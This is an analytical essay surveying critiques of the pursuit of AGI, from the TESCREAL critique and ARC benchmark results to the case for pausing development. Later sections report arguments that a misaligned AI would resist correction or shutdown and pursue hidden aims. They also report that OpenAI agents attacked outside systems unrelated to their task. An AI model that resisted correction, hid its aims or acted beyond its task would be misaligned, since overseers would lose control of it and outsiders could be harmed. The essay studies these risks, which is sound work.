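Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian, published a more hostile critique in 2024. They argue in the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, that nobody can properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety, and that the wish to build AGI grew out of the eugenics movement. These claims are logically independent, and the one about testing is stronger.

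Engineers usually test a product against its purpose. A lift has a maximum load, so they can overload it to see whether the cable holds, and they can test a cat recogniser on photographs of cats. But a system meant to do anything has no list of uses to test. Jaiswal (2025), summarising Gebru and Torres's paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, quotes them as writing that "one cannot design appropriate tests" to find out what such a system should and should not be used for. Gebru and Torres think this already makes today's general-purpose models unsafe, and want researchers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead.

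Developers can partly address this by testing a general-purpose model on a random sample of the requests people actually make. Suppose the model gives a dangerous answer to 0.1% of requests. The chance that 3,000 random requests would produce no dangerous answers is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a tester who finds none can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. That is useful, but at a billion requests a day it would still allow up to a million dangerous answers a day, and people who want to misuse the model will look for the requests that produce them.

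Developers can also put a general model inside a product with a narrow purpose. A hospital might use one only to summarise doctors' notes, and test it only on that. This solves much of the testing problem for businesses, but it helps little with OpenAI's plan to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI, whose appeal is that its owner can use it for anything. Gebru and Torres's argument about testing therefore does not depend on AGI being distant, and it gets stronger as systems become more general.

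### The ideologies behind the goal

Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements. Torres, a former member of one, describes each in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public conversation between the two. Transhumanists want to use technology to transform human beings, and extropianism was the first organised form of transhumanism, in the 1990s. Singularitarians emphasise an intelligence explosion, and cosmists want to settle space and re-engineer the universe. Rationalists try to reason better, effective altruists to do the most good they can, and longtermists to make the far future go well.

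A longtermist might value AGI above everything else. Torres cites an estimate that the reachable universe could hold 10⁵⁸ future people. Raising the chance of that future by one part in 10⁴⁰ would then be worth 10¹⁸ lives on average, more than a hundred million times the number of people now alive. On these numbers, a donation to an AGI laboratory could easily seem better than one that relieves poverty today.

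The link to eugenics is transhumanism, which eugenicists developed in the early twentieth century. Gebru and Torres argue that the old prejudices survive in today's movements, for example in their preoccupation with IQ. They also argue that rich supporters such as Elon Musk and Peter Thiel turned AGI from a fringe interest into a well-funded race. They accept that many people who work on AGI don't hold these views. Ahmed et al. (2026) build on their work in *Whose Safety?*, arguing that the utopia promised for all humanity in practice leaves out Black and other marginalised people.

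This history of the goal is incomplete. McCarthy and colleagues proposed to build general intelligence in 1955, decades before most of these movements existed, and Nilsson expected businesses to want it simply because machines would be cheaper than employees. The origin of an idea also doesn't settle whether the idea is good. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also introduced correlation and regression, which critics of AI rely on when they use statistics. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) recommends separating the general idea of AI safety from the objectionable versions of it, and recognising good faith where it exists.

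The history is more useful for explaining who chose the goal. When most researchers thought AGI was embarrassing, a few donors with unusual beliefs could still fund laboratories to pursue it. That is a good example of a goal lottery, regardless of when AGI arrives.

### The argument for specialists

Yann LeCun, the designer of LeNet, has long disliked the term AGI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, argues that even people are not generally intelligent. Magnus Carlsen may be the best chess player in history, but any decent chess program beats him, and such programs are not hard to write. According to the paper, people feel generally intelligent only because they cannot see their own blind spots.

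Demis Hassabis of DeepMind objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. There are 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, possible black-and-white pictures of 20 by 20 pixels. Almost every way of sorting them into two groups follows no pattern, so learning it would mean memorising a separate answer for each picture, which no brain or computer could do. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that people can learn only a tiny fraction of all possible tasks. But Hassabis's position seems stronger, because nobody wants the other tasks done, and Goldfeder and colleagues limit their own goal to tasks with some "utility".

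Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, that no learning method is best for every problem. Suppose a program sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and has to guess the third. Over all eight possible strings, any fixed rule is right exactly four times. One rule can do better than another only if some strings are more likely than others. Real-world data is uneven in this way, because objects persist and sentences follow grammar. The theorem therefore rules out a system that is best at everything, but not one that outperforms people at most paid work. Goldfeder and colleagues object to definitions based on human abilities mainly because those abilities are not truly "general", a problem that a change of name would fix. Their table of failed definitions lists OpenAI's twice, once credited to other researchers.

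Goldfeder and colleagues' practical argument is better. Resources are limited, and tasks can interfere with each other. If raising a parameter would improve translation but lowering it would improve chess, training one network on both changes the parameter by an average that suits neither. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, succeeded in 2021 because it was designed for that one task. The researchers conclude that we should use separate AIs for folding proteins and folding laundry.

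AlphaFold is only one favourable example, however, and learning one task can also help a system with another. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this, and they allow that one system might match the specialists if it sent each task to a specialised part of itself. Some large language models already do this. If such systems are allowed, the argument barely counts against general-purpose systems, since the user would still have a single machine for both protein folding and laundry.

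The proposed alternative, "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", is an AI that can learn to beat people at anything they can do, and can also learn useful tasks they can't. This is more ambitious than the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter, and it resembles the "educable" system that Nilsson wanted in 2005. The proposal doesn't define "utility", which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would presumably call generality debt.

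Although they reject the word "generality", they do propose a way to measure progress: how quickly a system learns new skills. A tester could draw 200 tasks from a long list, keep them secret from the developers, and count how many a system learns to do well and how many examples it needs for each. Generality would then be an engineering property, like a car's fuel consumption. Someone would still have to choose the list, and with it the abilities that matter, but everyone could see the choice and argue about it. This is the best reply to critics who say that generality is too vague to aim at.

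The case for specialist systems can hold even if AGI is near, as long as they continue to do better than general models for the same cost. It would fail if one general model could match them cheaply.

### Whether AGI is a milestone at all

Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" in 2015, and the comparison with the atomic bomb is still common. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, argue that the comparison fails because everyone could see that the bomb had worked, and it changed the world at once. By contrast, when OpenAI released its model o3 in April 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI while others saw only a small improvement, and it made little practical difference who was right.

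*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicts that the effects of AI will take decades, because people must first build products with new AI methods and those products then spread slowly through society. A model might read X-rays better than any radiologist, but hospitals would still need software that works with their records, staff who know when to overrule it, and rules about who is liable for mistakes. Electricity and computers took decades to spread for similar reasons.

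OpenAI's definition therefore describes the world more than an AI system. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher, for instance, depends partly on whether people let it run experiments on patients. Narayanan and Kapoor think people shouldn't, in which case no system could do the whole job, however capable. In discussing danger, they likewise distinguish a system's capability from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do. They therefore see no level of capability at which humanity must lose control.

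This argument also holds if AGI is near. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that an improved o3 might well meet some definitions of AGI, and that little would happen if it did. But the argument depends on slow diffusion, and diffusion may be fast inside AI laboratories. A laboratory that builds an automated researcher can put it to work the same day, without waiting for a hospital or a regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they could be wrong about AI improving itself without limit, and they want early warning systems for it. They add that definitions of AGI would not help, because a system could meet them without being able to improve itself, or improve itself without meeting them.

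Part of the dispute may be about words. Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives leave most of their big decisions to AI. *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that such systems would be hard to distinguish from AGI.

A last reply to all these critics is that others will pursue the goal even if they set it aside. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give good evidence for this, noting that hundreds of thousands of people have the relevant skills and that in 2025 Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones. So researchers who dislike the goal still have reason to prepare for AGI, and they can do so without pursuing it themselves, by working on testing, medical data or the law. The same evidence suggests that a laboratory that gets there first would have little time to use its lead, because rivals could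 catch up within a year.

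## The case for seeking general intelligence by new methods

Some researchers want general intelligence as much as OpenAI does but think scaling present models is the wrong way to get it. They would first do basic research on questions such as how a machine could learn from a few examples or understand the physical world. About three quarters of the researchers who answered AAAI's 2025 question on scaling shared their doubt about it. Evidence of what present methods can do is directly relevant, because the dispute is about method.

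### Marcus's critique of deep learning

The psychologist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* in January 2018, ten months before Sutskever's talk. He listed ten limits of deep learning, among them that it needed enormous amounts of data, could not tell causes from correlations, was hard to combine with existing knowledge, and gave answers that nobody could fully trust.

One of Marcus's examples is the invented word "schmister", meaning a sister over 10 but under 21. A person who hears this definition can immediately say whether they have any schmisters. Deep-learning systems in 2018 could not learn from a definition and needed thousands of labelled cases. Another example is the Atari game *Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. DeepMind's program played it better than people, but when other researchers moved the paddle slightly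 higher on the screen, a similar program failed. Marcus concluded that that program had never learned what a paddle or a wall was.

Marcus proposed keeping deep learning but combining it with symbol manipulation, the older approach in which a program applies explicit rules to variables. In the 1990s he had trained networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. When given an odd number, the networks still tended to put 0 at the end. A symbolic program that stores the rule "output = *x*" copies any number correctly. Marcus also wanted researchers to borrow more from child psychology and to set harder tests, such as having a program play games it had never played, or having a robot put up a tent or assemble IKEA shelves from the instructions.

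Any current language model can handle "schmister", so Marcus's complaint about definitions is out of date, but his remedy has some support. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, presents a program with no neural network that solved 13% of a hard set of visual puzzles for a small fraction of a cent each. Combining it with the neural program that had won the previous year's contest with 24% raised the score to 32%. By then large language models were solving more than 90% of such puzzles, so the hybrid's advantage was its lower cost.

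### Chollet's definition of intelligence

The puzzles come from François Chollet, who argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that researchers were measuring the wrong thing. A high score on a task shows skill, and a developer can buy skill with enough data or enough hand-written rules. Chollet defined intelligence instead as efficiency in acquiring new skills. For a single task, a simplified version of his formula is

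(skill reached × difficulty of generalisation) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience),

averaged over all the tasks that count. The difficulty of generalisation is how far the task differs from anything the system has prepared for. A program that looks up stored answers gets zero, because it generalises to nothing. If two programs start with negligible knowledge and become equally good at Go, one after 1,000 games and the other after a million, the faster learner scores about a thousand times higher.

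Chollet made a benchmark called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to go with the definition. In one of its puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of grids. The left grid of each pair has 3 × 3 squares, some coloured and some black. The right grid has 9 × 9 squares, divided into nine 3 × 3 blocks. Wherever a square on the left is coloured, the matching block on the right is a copy of the whole left grid, and the other blocks are black. The solver then gets a new 3 × 3 grid and must fill in all 81 squares of its partner correctly. Most people see the rule within a minute. They need to know what a copy is and how to count, but no school subject helps, and because every puzzle has a different rule, memorising old ones should help little.

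### ARC scores from 2019 to 2026

For five years, scores on the ARC puzzles looked like strong evidence against scaling. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and the far more capable GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. Programs built specially for the puzzles did better. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reported that a public contest had raised the best score on hidden puzzles from 33% to 55.5%, still short of the 85% target.

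Two weeks after their cut-off date, OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, and 88% with much more compute. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o3 to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Chollet called this a real breakthrough and said that giving GPT-4 more compute could not have produced the same result.

A harder version with the same format, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. By December, according to ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the contests, the best commercial model solved 38% of the puzzles at $2.20 each. A system that made Google's Gemini 3 Pro check and revise its answers solved 54% at about $30 each. ARC Prize had put the cost of paying people at about $17 a puzzle. Scores have since passed 90%, including on cheap hardware. Entries in the 2026 contest run offline on a few chips, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91%,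 compared with 24% for the previous year's winner.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple video games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on how many moves a system needs compared with people, so a system gets little credit for winning by blind trial and error. That spring GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 replays of their games and finds that the models often worked out what a single move did but were wrong about how the game as a whole worked.

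By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%. The table gives the record for all three versions. The latest scores come from ARC Prize's *Results* and, for the standard setup, from Faisal.

| Version | Task | People | First scores of general-purpose models | Best score by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer a rule from pairs of grids | About 64% on average | 0% (GPT-3) | 98.5% |
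| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | The same, with harder rules | About 60% on average; at least two people solved every puzzle | Under 5% | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Work out and win an unfamiliar game | People can solve every game | Under 1% | 100% with retained reasoning; 81.2% in the standard setup |

The two figures for ARC-AGI-3 come from different ways of connecting a model to the game. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses that reasoning when it gets too long. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% with notes alone and 98.6% with its reasoning retained, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

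Chollet thinks a general system should face any new task without special help from people, according to the technology news site The Decoder. ARC Prize therefore thinks a future AGI should pass in the standard setup, which no model has done yet. But the higher score seems the fairer comparison with people, because a person playing a game remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, while a model that has to rely on its own notes doesn't.

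Astra also learned quickly. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, taken the median number of moves among those who finished it. With its reasoning retained, Astra needed fewer moves than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize admits that it had expected people to stay ahead on this measure.

Astra cost much more than people, however. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, while ARC Prize paid human players about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 per game finished. The same money would have paid for more than a thousand human attempts.

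Some of the gain may come from practice on similar material. In 2025 ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 used the correct colour code for ARC's grids although the test had not mentioned colours, and concluded that the model had probably seen a lot of ARC data in training. The hidden puzzles are new, but the kind of task is familiar to a model that has trained on thousands of similar ones. Leaderboard scores suggest that this matters. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 82% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026 and under 3% on ARC-AGI-3, which uses games. If skill at the grid puzzles were general, more of it should have carried over to the games.

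### LeCun's world models

Yann LeCun's objection to language models is that text leaves out most of what people know about the world. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, so the child has received about 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data. That is roughly as much data as the text used to train a large language model, which a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read. LeCun infers that most early learning comes from watching and touching things. The comparison is suggestive, but much of what a child sees is repetitive, and children born blind also develop general intelligence.

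LeCun has also argued that language models must fail on long answers. If each word has a probability *e* of being a mistake, an answer of *n* words is entirely correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 0.1%, a 5,000-word answer has less than a 1% chance of being entirely correct. But the formula assumes that the model can never recover from a mistake. Reasoning models often correct their own errors, and they solve hard problems with chains of reasoning far longer than 5,000 words, so this argument has proved wrong.

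LeCun's alternative is a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, including the effects of actions the machine might take. He thinks it should not predict every pixel, because nobody can foresee how each leaf on a tree will move. In the design he set out in 2022, an encoder *E* turns each video frame *x* into a shorter list of numbers, *E*(*x*), and a predictor *P* takes that list and an action *a* and estimates the list for the next frame. Training reduces the difference between *P*(*E*(*x*ₜ), *a*ₜ) and *E*(*x*ₜ₊₁). Prediction would be trivial if the encoder gave every frame the same list, so researchers need extra techniques to prevent this. To plan, the machine tries many series of actions in the model and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal.

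Meta's V-JEPA 2, which LeCun helped make in 2025, is the best-known test of this design. It learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from less than 62 hours of video of robot arms. Without further training, it controlled arms in two laboratories it had no data from, and picked up an object and put it in the right place 65% to 80% of the time. That is impressive for so little robot data, but the task was simple, and the researchers had to supply pictures of the intermediate steps.

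LeCun left Meta to start Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company based on this idea. When it raised about $1 billion in March 2026, it had no product, and its chief executive said that it would begin with fundamental research. Its case rested on results from Meta like these, which show that world models can work for simple manipulation but not that they lead to general intelligence. Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 weakens LeCun's position only a little. A language model can evidently work out the rules of a small, unfamiliar world, but the games are two-dimensional and fully predictable, while LeCun's argument concerns physical settings such as kitchens and streets.

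### Sutskever's return to research

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an interview with him titled *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He did not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, so he thought the field needed new ideas again.

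Sutskever's main reason was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He described a model that fixes a bug but introduces a second one, then brings back the first when asked to fix the second. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, but will probably have a worse career than a classmate who does well after 100 hours. He suspected that companies were making the problem worse by designing training tasks that resembled the benchmarks they wanted to do well on.

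Sutskever accepted that evolution has largely prepared people to see and move, but people also learn mathematics and programming from little data, and our ancestors did neither. He inferred that people have a better way of learning than machines do, which machines could in principle share. He had ideas about what it was but would not discuss them publicly.

Sutskever had changed his mind less than the headlines suggested. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) records that, two days after the first reports, he clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing. He told Patel that a system able to learn like a person might be 5 to 20 years away, so he still thought AGI might be fairly near. But he had changed his mind about the goal. He now thought the term AGI was misleading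 because people start work knowing little and learn on the job, so by its standard "a human being is not an AGI." He would rather build something like a brilliant 15-year-old who could learn any profession.

SSI has since turned to scaling as well. NVIDIA (2026) announced in July that it had invested in SSI and would supply systems that raise SSI's compute about tenfold. Sutskever said SSI had research worth scaling up. NVIDIA's engineers saw some of that research before the deal, but NVIDIA profits from selling the chips, and SSI keeps its results secret.

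### Which missing abilities have models gained?

The AGI chapter of AAAI's March 2025 report lists abilities that AI systems at the time lacked, including continual learning, long-term planning, episodic memory (remembering particular past events) and causal reasoning. The ARC-AGI-3 results are relevant to all four.

Planning and causal reasoning have improved the most. Astra wrote down the rules of each game in its own shorthand and used them to plan long series of moves. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote programs to predict what guards and patrols would do, and checked the predictions against the game. This is causal reasoning of a sort, since Astra acted, watched the effect and corrected its theory. But in these games the same move in the same position always has the same result. A doctor testing whether a drug works has to deal with chance, patients who would have recovered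 anyway, and experiments that aren't allowed.

Software around the models now supplies some episodic memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits the gain to letting GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. Alexis Fox and colleagues won the 2026 contest's best-paper prize for a system that stores everything a model has seen and done and lets the model search that record with code.

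Continual learning has advanced least. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system, built on an open language model, that scored 76% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard. As it plays, the system saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files, but the model's parameters stay the same, so the model itself doesn't improve with practice. Keeping notes this way may be enough for many jobs, though nobody yet knows how many.

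### Did scaling bring the barriers down?

The usual reply to all these critics is Sutskever's 2018 argument that larger models or better training keep overcoming the supposed barriers. His evidence was selective, a problem ARC largely avoids because a sceptic designed it to be easy for people and hard for machines, and published each version before models could solve it.

Models have now solved all three versions of ARC-AGI, at least when their reasoning is retained, and the critics have been too pessimistic about the pace of progress. In December 2025 ARC Prize wrote that ARC-AGI-3 would probably require new ideas, and that machines able to adapt very efficiently and produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still science fiction. Within nine months Astra was learning ARC-AGI-3's games in fewer moves than most people, though it had not shown that kind of innovation. ARC Prize is now preparing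 a fourth version, due in early 2027, to test whether systems can invent new ideas. It can fairly deny changing its standard for AGI, since it said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

There is much less evidence that size alone is enough. Four years of larger models raised the score on the original puzzles by about five points, and then a new kind of training raised it by about seventy. Reasoning was the kind of new idea Chollet had said was necessary. But it came from a laboratory that was also scaling, and it improved large language models rather than replacing them. That counts against doing basic research first and scaling later.

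ARC barely tests the critics' claim that people learn more efficiently than models. Chollet's formula divides by all of a system's prior knowledge and experience, but ARC-AGI-3 counts only the moves made within a game. Before its first move, Astra had learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. A test that counted that experience would probably still show that people learn much more efficiently, which is what Sutskever meant when he said that models generalise badly. This may not matter for OpenAI's goal, since the Charter requires only that a system outperform people at their work, however much data it needed.

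## The case for not building general intelligence yet

Some critics of OpenAI's mission accept most of its 2018 argument. They agree that deep learning has advanced fast, that AGI may be near, and that people need time to prepare. But they think nobody should build AGI before someone knows how to control it, so they see fast progress as a reason to hold back.

### Why a mistake might be permanent

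Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Developers cannot yet reliably give an AI system the aims they intend.
2. A system with the wrong aims that was much more capable than people could stop them from correcting it.
3. Developers therefore need to solve this problem before they build such a system.
4. Competition between laboratories and countries leaves too little time for that.
5. So developers should hold back, and governments should make sure that they all do.

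Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the case most strongly in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow AI systems rather than design them. Training adjusts billions of parameters until the outputs score well, but many different aims could produce the same outputs, and nobody can yet read a system's aims from its parameters. They compare this to evolution, which gave our ancestors a taste for sugar because it helped them survive and reproduce. People later invented sweeteners that have the taste without the calories. Likewise, an AI system might behave well in training but pursue something different once it had new options.

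An AI system could achieve almost any goal more easily if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect a superintelligence to resist correction even if nobody designed it to want to survive. Developers can test weaker systems first, but they would have to build a system capable of taking over before they could learn how such a system behaves.

One weakness of the evolution analogy is that natural selection could not inspect people or plan ahead, whereas developers can study a model and retrain it many times before release. Current models also mostly do what people ask, but it is hard to know whether this will last. A Google DeepMind researcher who uses the name Xerxes wrote that developers can test whether an AI system behaves well, but not yet "whether it will keep behaving well when it matters". The comment appears in *Frontier Lab Employee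 Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi. Yudkowsky and Soares's reasons do not justify their near-certainty that everyone would die, but a person who put the chance at 10% might still want to wait.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, is more hopeful. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he blames the danger on giving machines a fixed objective. A robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch coffee when off. Russell would instead make machines uncertain about what people want.

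Russell and his colleagues worked out why this could help. Suppose a robot is considering an action that has the value *U* to its owner. Acting at once is worth the average of *U*, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot lets an owner who knows *U* decide, the result is worth the average of max(*U*, 0), because the owner will stop any harmful action. This is never less than the value of either other option. If *U* has a 60% chance of being +10 and a 40% chance of being −10, acting at once is worth 2 on average and letting the owner decide is worth 6. A robot that is certain *U* is +10 gains nothing by letting the owner decide, so it has no reason to keep its off switch working. The calculation assumes that the owner judges correctly, and it does not show how to train a large language model to have this kind of uncertainty. Russell wants researchers to finish that work before they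 build AGI.

The step about competition resembles the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. Suppose two laboratories each gain 3 if both go slowly and 2 if both race, but if only one races, it gains 4 and the other gains 1. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the comparison to the leading companies. The comparison is imperfect, because a laboratory that expected a race to kill everyone would gain nothing by winning. The dilemma persists because laboratories disagree about the danger, or because each trusts itself more than it trusts its rivals.

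### Getting the benefits from limited systems

Researchers could hold off on AGI and still develop AI. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could get most of what they want from superintelligence without building a single superintelligent agent, a system that acts on its own to pursue goals. He expected AI to grow as a collection of services, each with a limited task, budget and deadline. In a hospital, one service might read scans, another propose treatments, and a third check for dangerous drug combinations, while a doctor made the decisions. Other services could design and test new ones, so even AI research could speed up without any system having its own long-term aims.

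Drexler was right that AI would spread as services, but a single general-purpose model now provides many of them. A general model can still work on one limited task at a time, so this is a smaller problem for the proposal than it seems.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, would rather build a system that has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions but never act. It would keep many theories of how the world works, weight each by how well it fits the data, and average their predictions.

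Scientist AI could also check actions that other AI systems propose. Suppose an agent proposes a change to a hospital's software. A theory with a weight of 70% implies no risk of serious harm, one with 20% implies a risk of 0.1%, and one with 10% implies a risk of 30%. The weighted average risk is 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 3%. Scientist AI would therefore advise against the change, even though the most probable theory implies it is safe.

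Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea. The paper is a research plan rather than a test of a finished system. Someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by writing a short program that repeatedly queries it for the action that would best achieve a goal and then carries out each answer. Preventing that would take rules about who may use Scientist AI and how.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues that the main danger lies in combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. AlphaFold is highly skilled but neither general nor autonomous, and a self-driving car is autonomous but not very general, so both could continue as tools. To prevent the full combination, he proposes legal limits on the speed at which systems run and on training compute, which he would cap at about 10²⁷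 operations. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per word, a network with a trillion parameters would reach the cap after about 170 trillion words. A fixed cap would become weaker as training methods improved. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, then after five years the cap would allow systems that would originally have needed 32 times the cap.

All of these designs give up some of the commercial value of autonomy. If a job takes an agent 100 steps and a person spends five minutes approving each one, the approvals alone take more than eight hours. A company that trusts its agent can skip the approvals, and its rivals will be tempted to follow. Limited systems would probably need a law or an international agreement to protect them.

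### Proposals to slow or stop development

Proposals for such limits range from a permanent ban to preparing for a slowdown that may never happen.

| Proposal | What it would stop | What it would allow | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Superintelligence, until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Anything less capable, including some forms of AGI | Public appeal without legal force |
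| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing yet; it asks for tools that could slow automated AI research later | All current work | OpenAI and Anthropic support it, but it binds nobody |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Superintelligence and its "precursors" permanently; other advanced AI development until a regulator has set rules | Less advanced AI now; other advanced systems later, with federal approval | Before Congress, not law |
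| Dario Amodei's plan, November 2026 | Training or release of models that fail safety requirements; immediate use of a much stronger model to build the next | Continued progress at a slower pace | Outline for a law; Anthropic follows parts of it voluntarily |

The Future of Life Institute organised the October 2025 statement. Its signatories include Bengio, Russell, the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. More than 100,000 other people had signed by the end of the year. The signatories want a ban until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". They don't specify who would decide when scientists had reached that consensus.

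*Pacing the Frontier*, the letter from AI company staff, had 1,324 signatures by 2 August 2026. Willison lists Ilya Sutskever, who made OpenAI's argument in 2018, as a signatory. About 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed on the day the letter appeared, according to a rough count that thezvi reproduces. OpenAI wrote that AI development may one day accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it, which is consistent with its earlier support for an international body able to slow development.

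Soares considers the letter too soft. He argues that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of collapse, the authorities would close it immediately, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring. But a letter that was blunter about the danger would have lost many signatures. People could sign this one even if they doubted that a slowdown would ever be necessary.

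Dario Amodei, who co-wrote OpenAI's study of compute and now runs Anthropic, also signed, and soon asked for more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that summer a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones they had then. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers today's models much better subjects, and thinks an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk.

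Amodei then outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). As Parekh (2026) explains in the newsletter post *AI*, the legislation would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using it internally. Government or licensed testers could block training as well as release. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as supervisors do in some banks. Companies would also have to wait before using a significantly stronger model to improve the next one.

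Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). The company has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei calls this delay "very substantial", given that American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026).

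The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the offer of a 14-day wait to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He supposes that six more generations of models would bring AI to a critical level. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. Even this is an upper limit, because researchers could keep improving AI with older models while they waited.

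The strictest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The act's name is misleading because its definition includes systems that match people across a broad range of tasks, according to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, so the act would almost certainly outlaw what OpenAI is trying to build. Individuals who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

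The act would also ban any system with one of six "precursor" traits. These include the ability to deceive people and the ability to modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Another is the ability to automate AI research, which OpenAI has declared its goal for the next few years. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) notes that the sponsors described today's models as able to automate such research. By their account, the permanent ban would therefore cover systems already in use. This seems to be a serious drafting flaw, since Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs.

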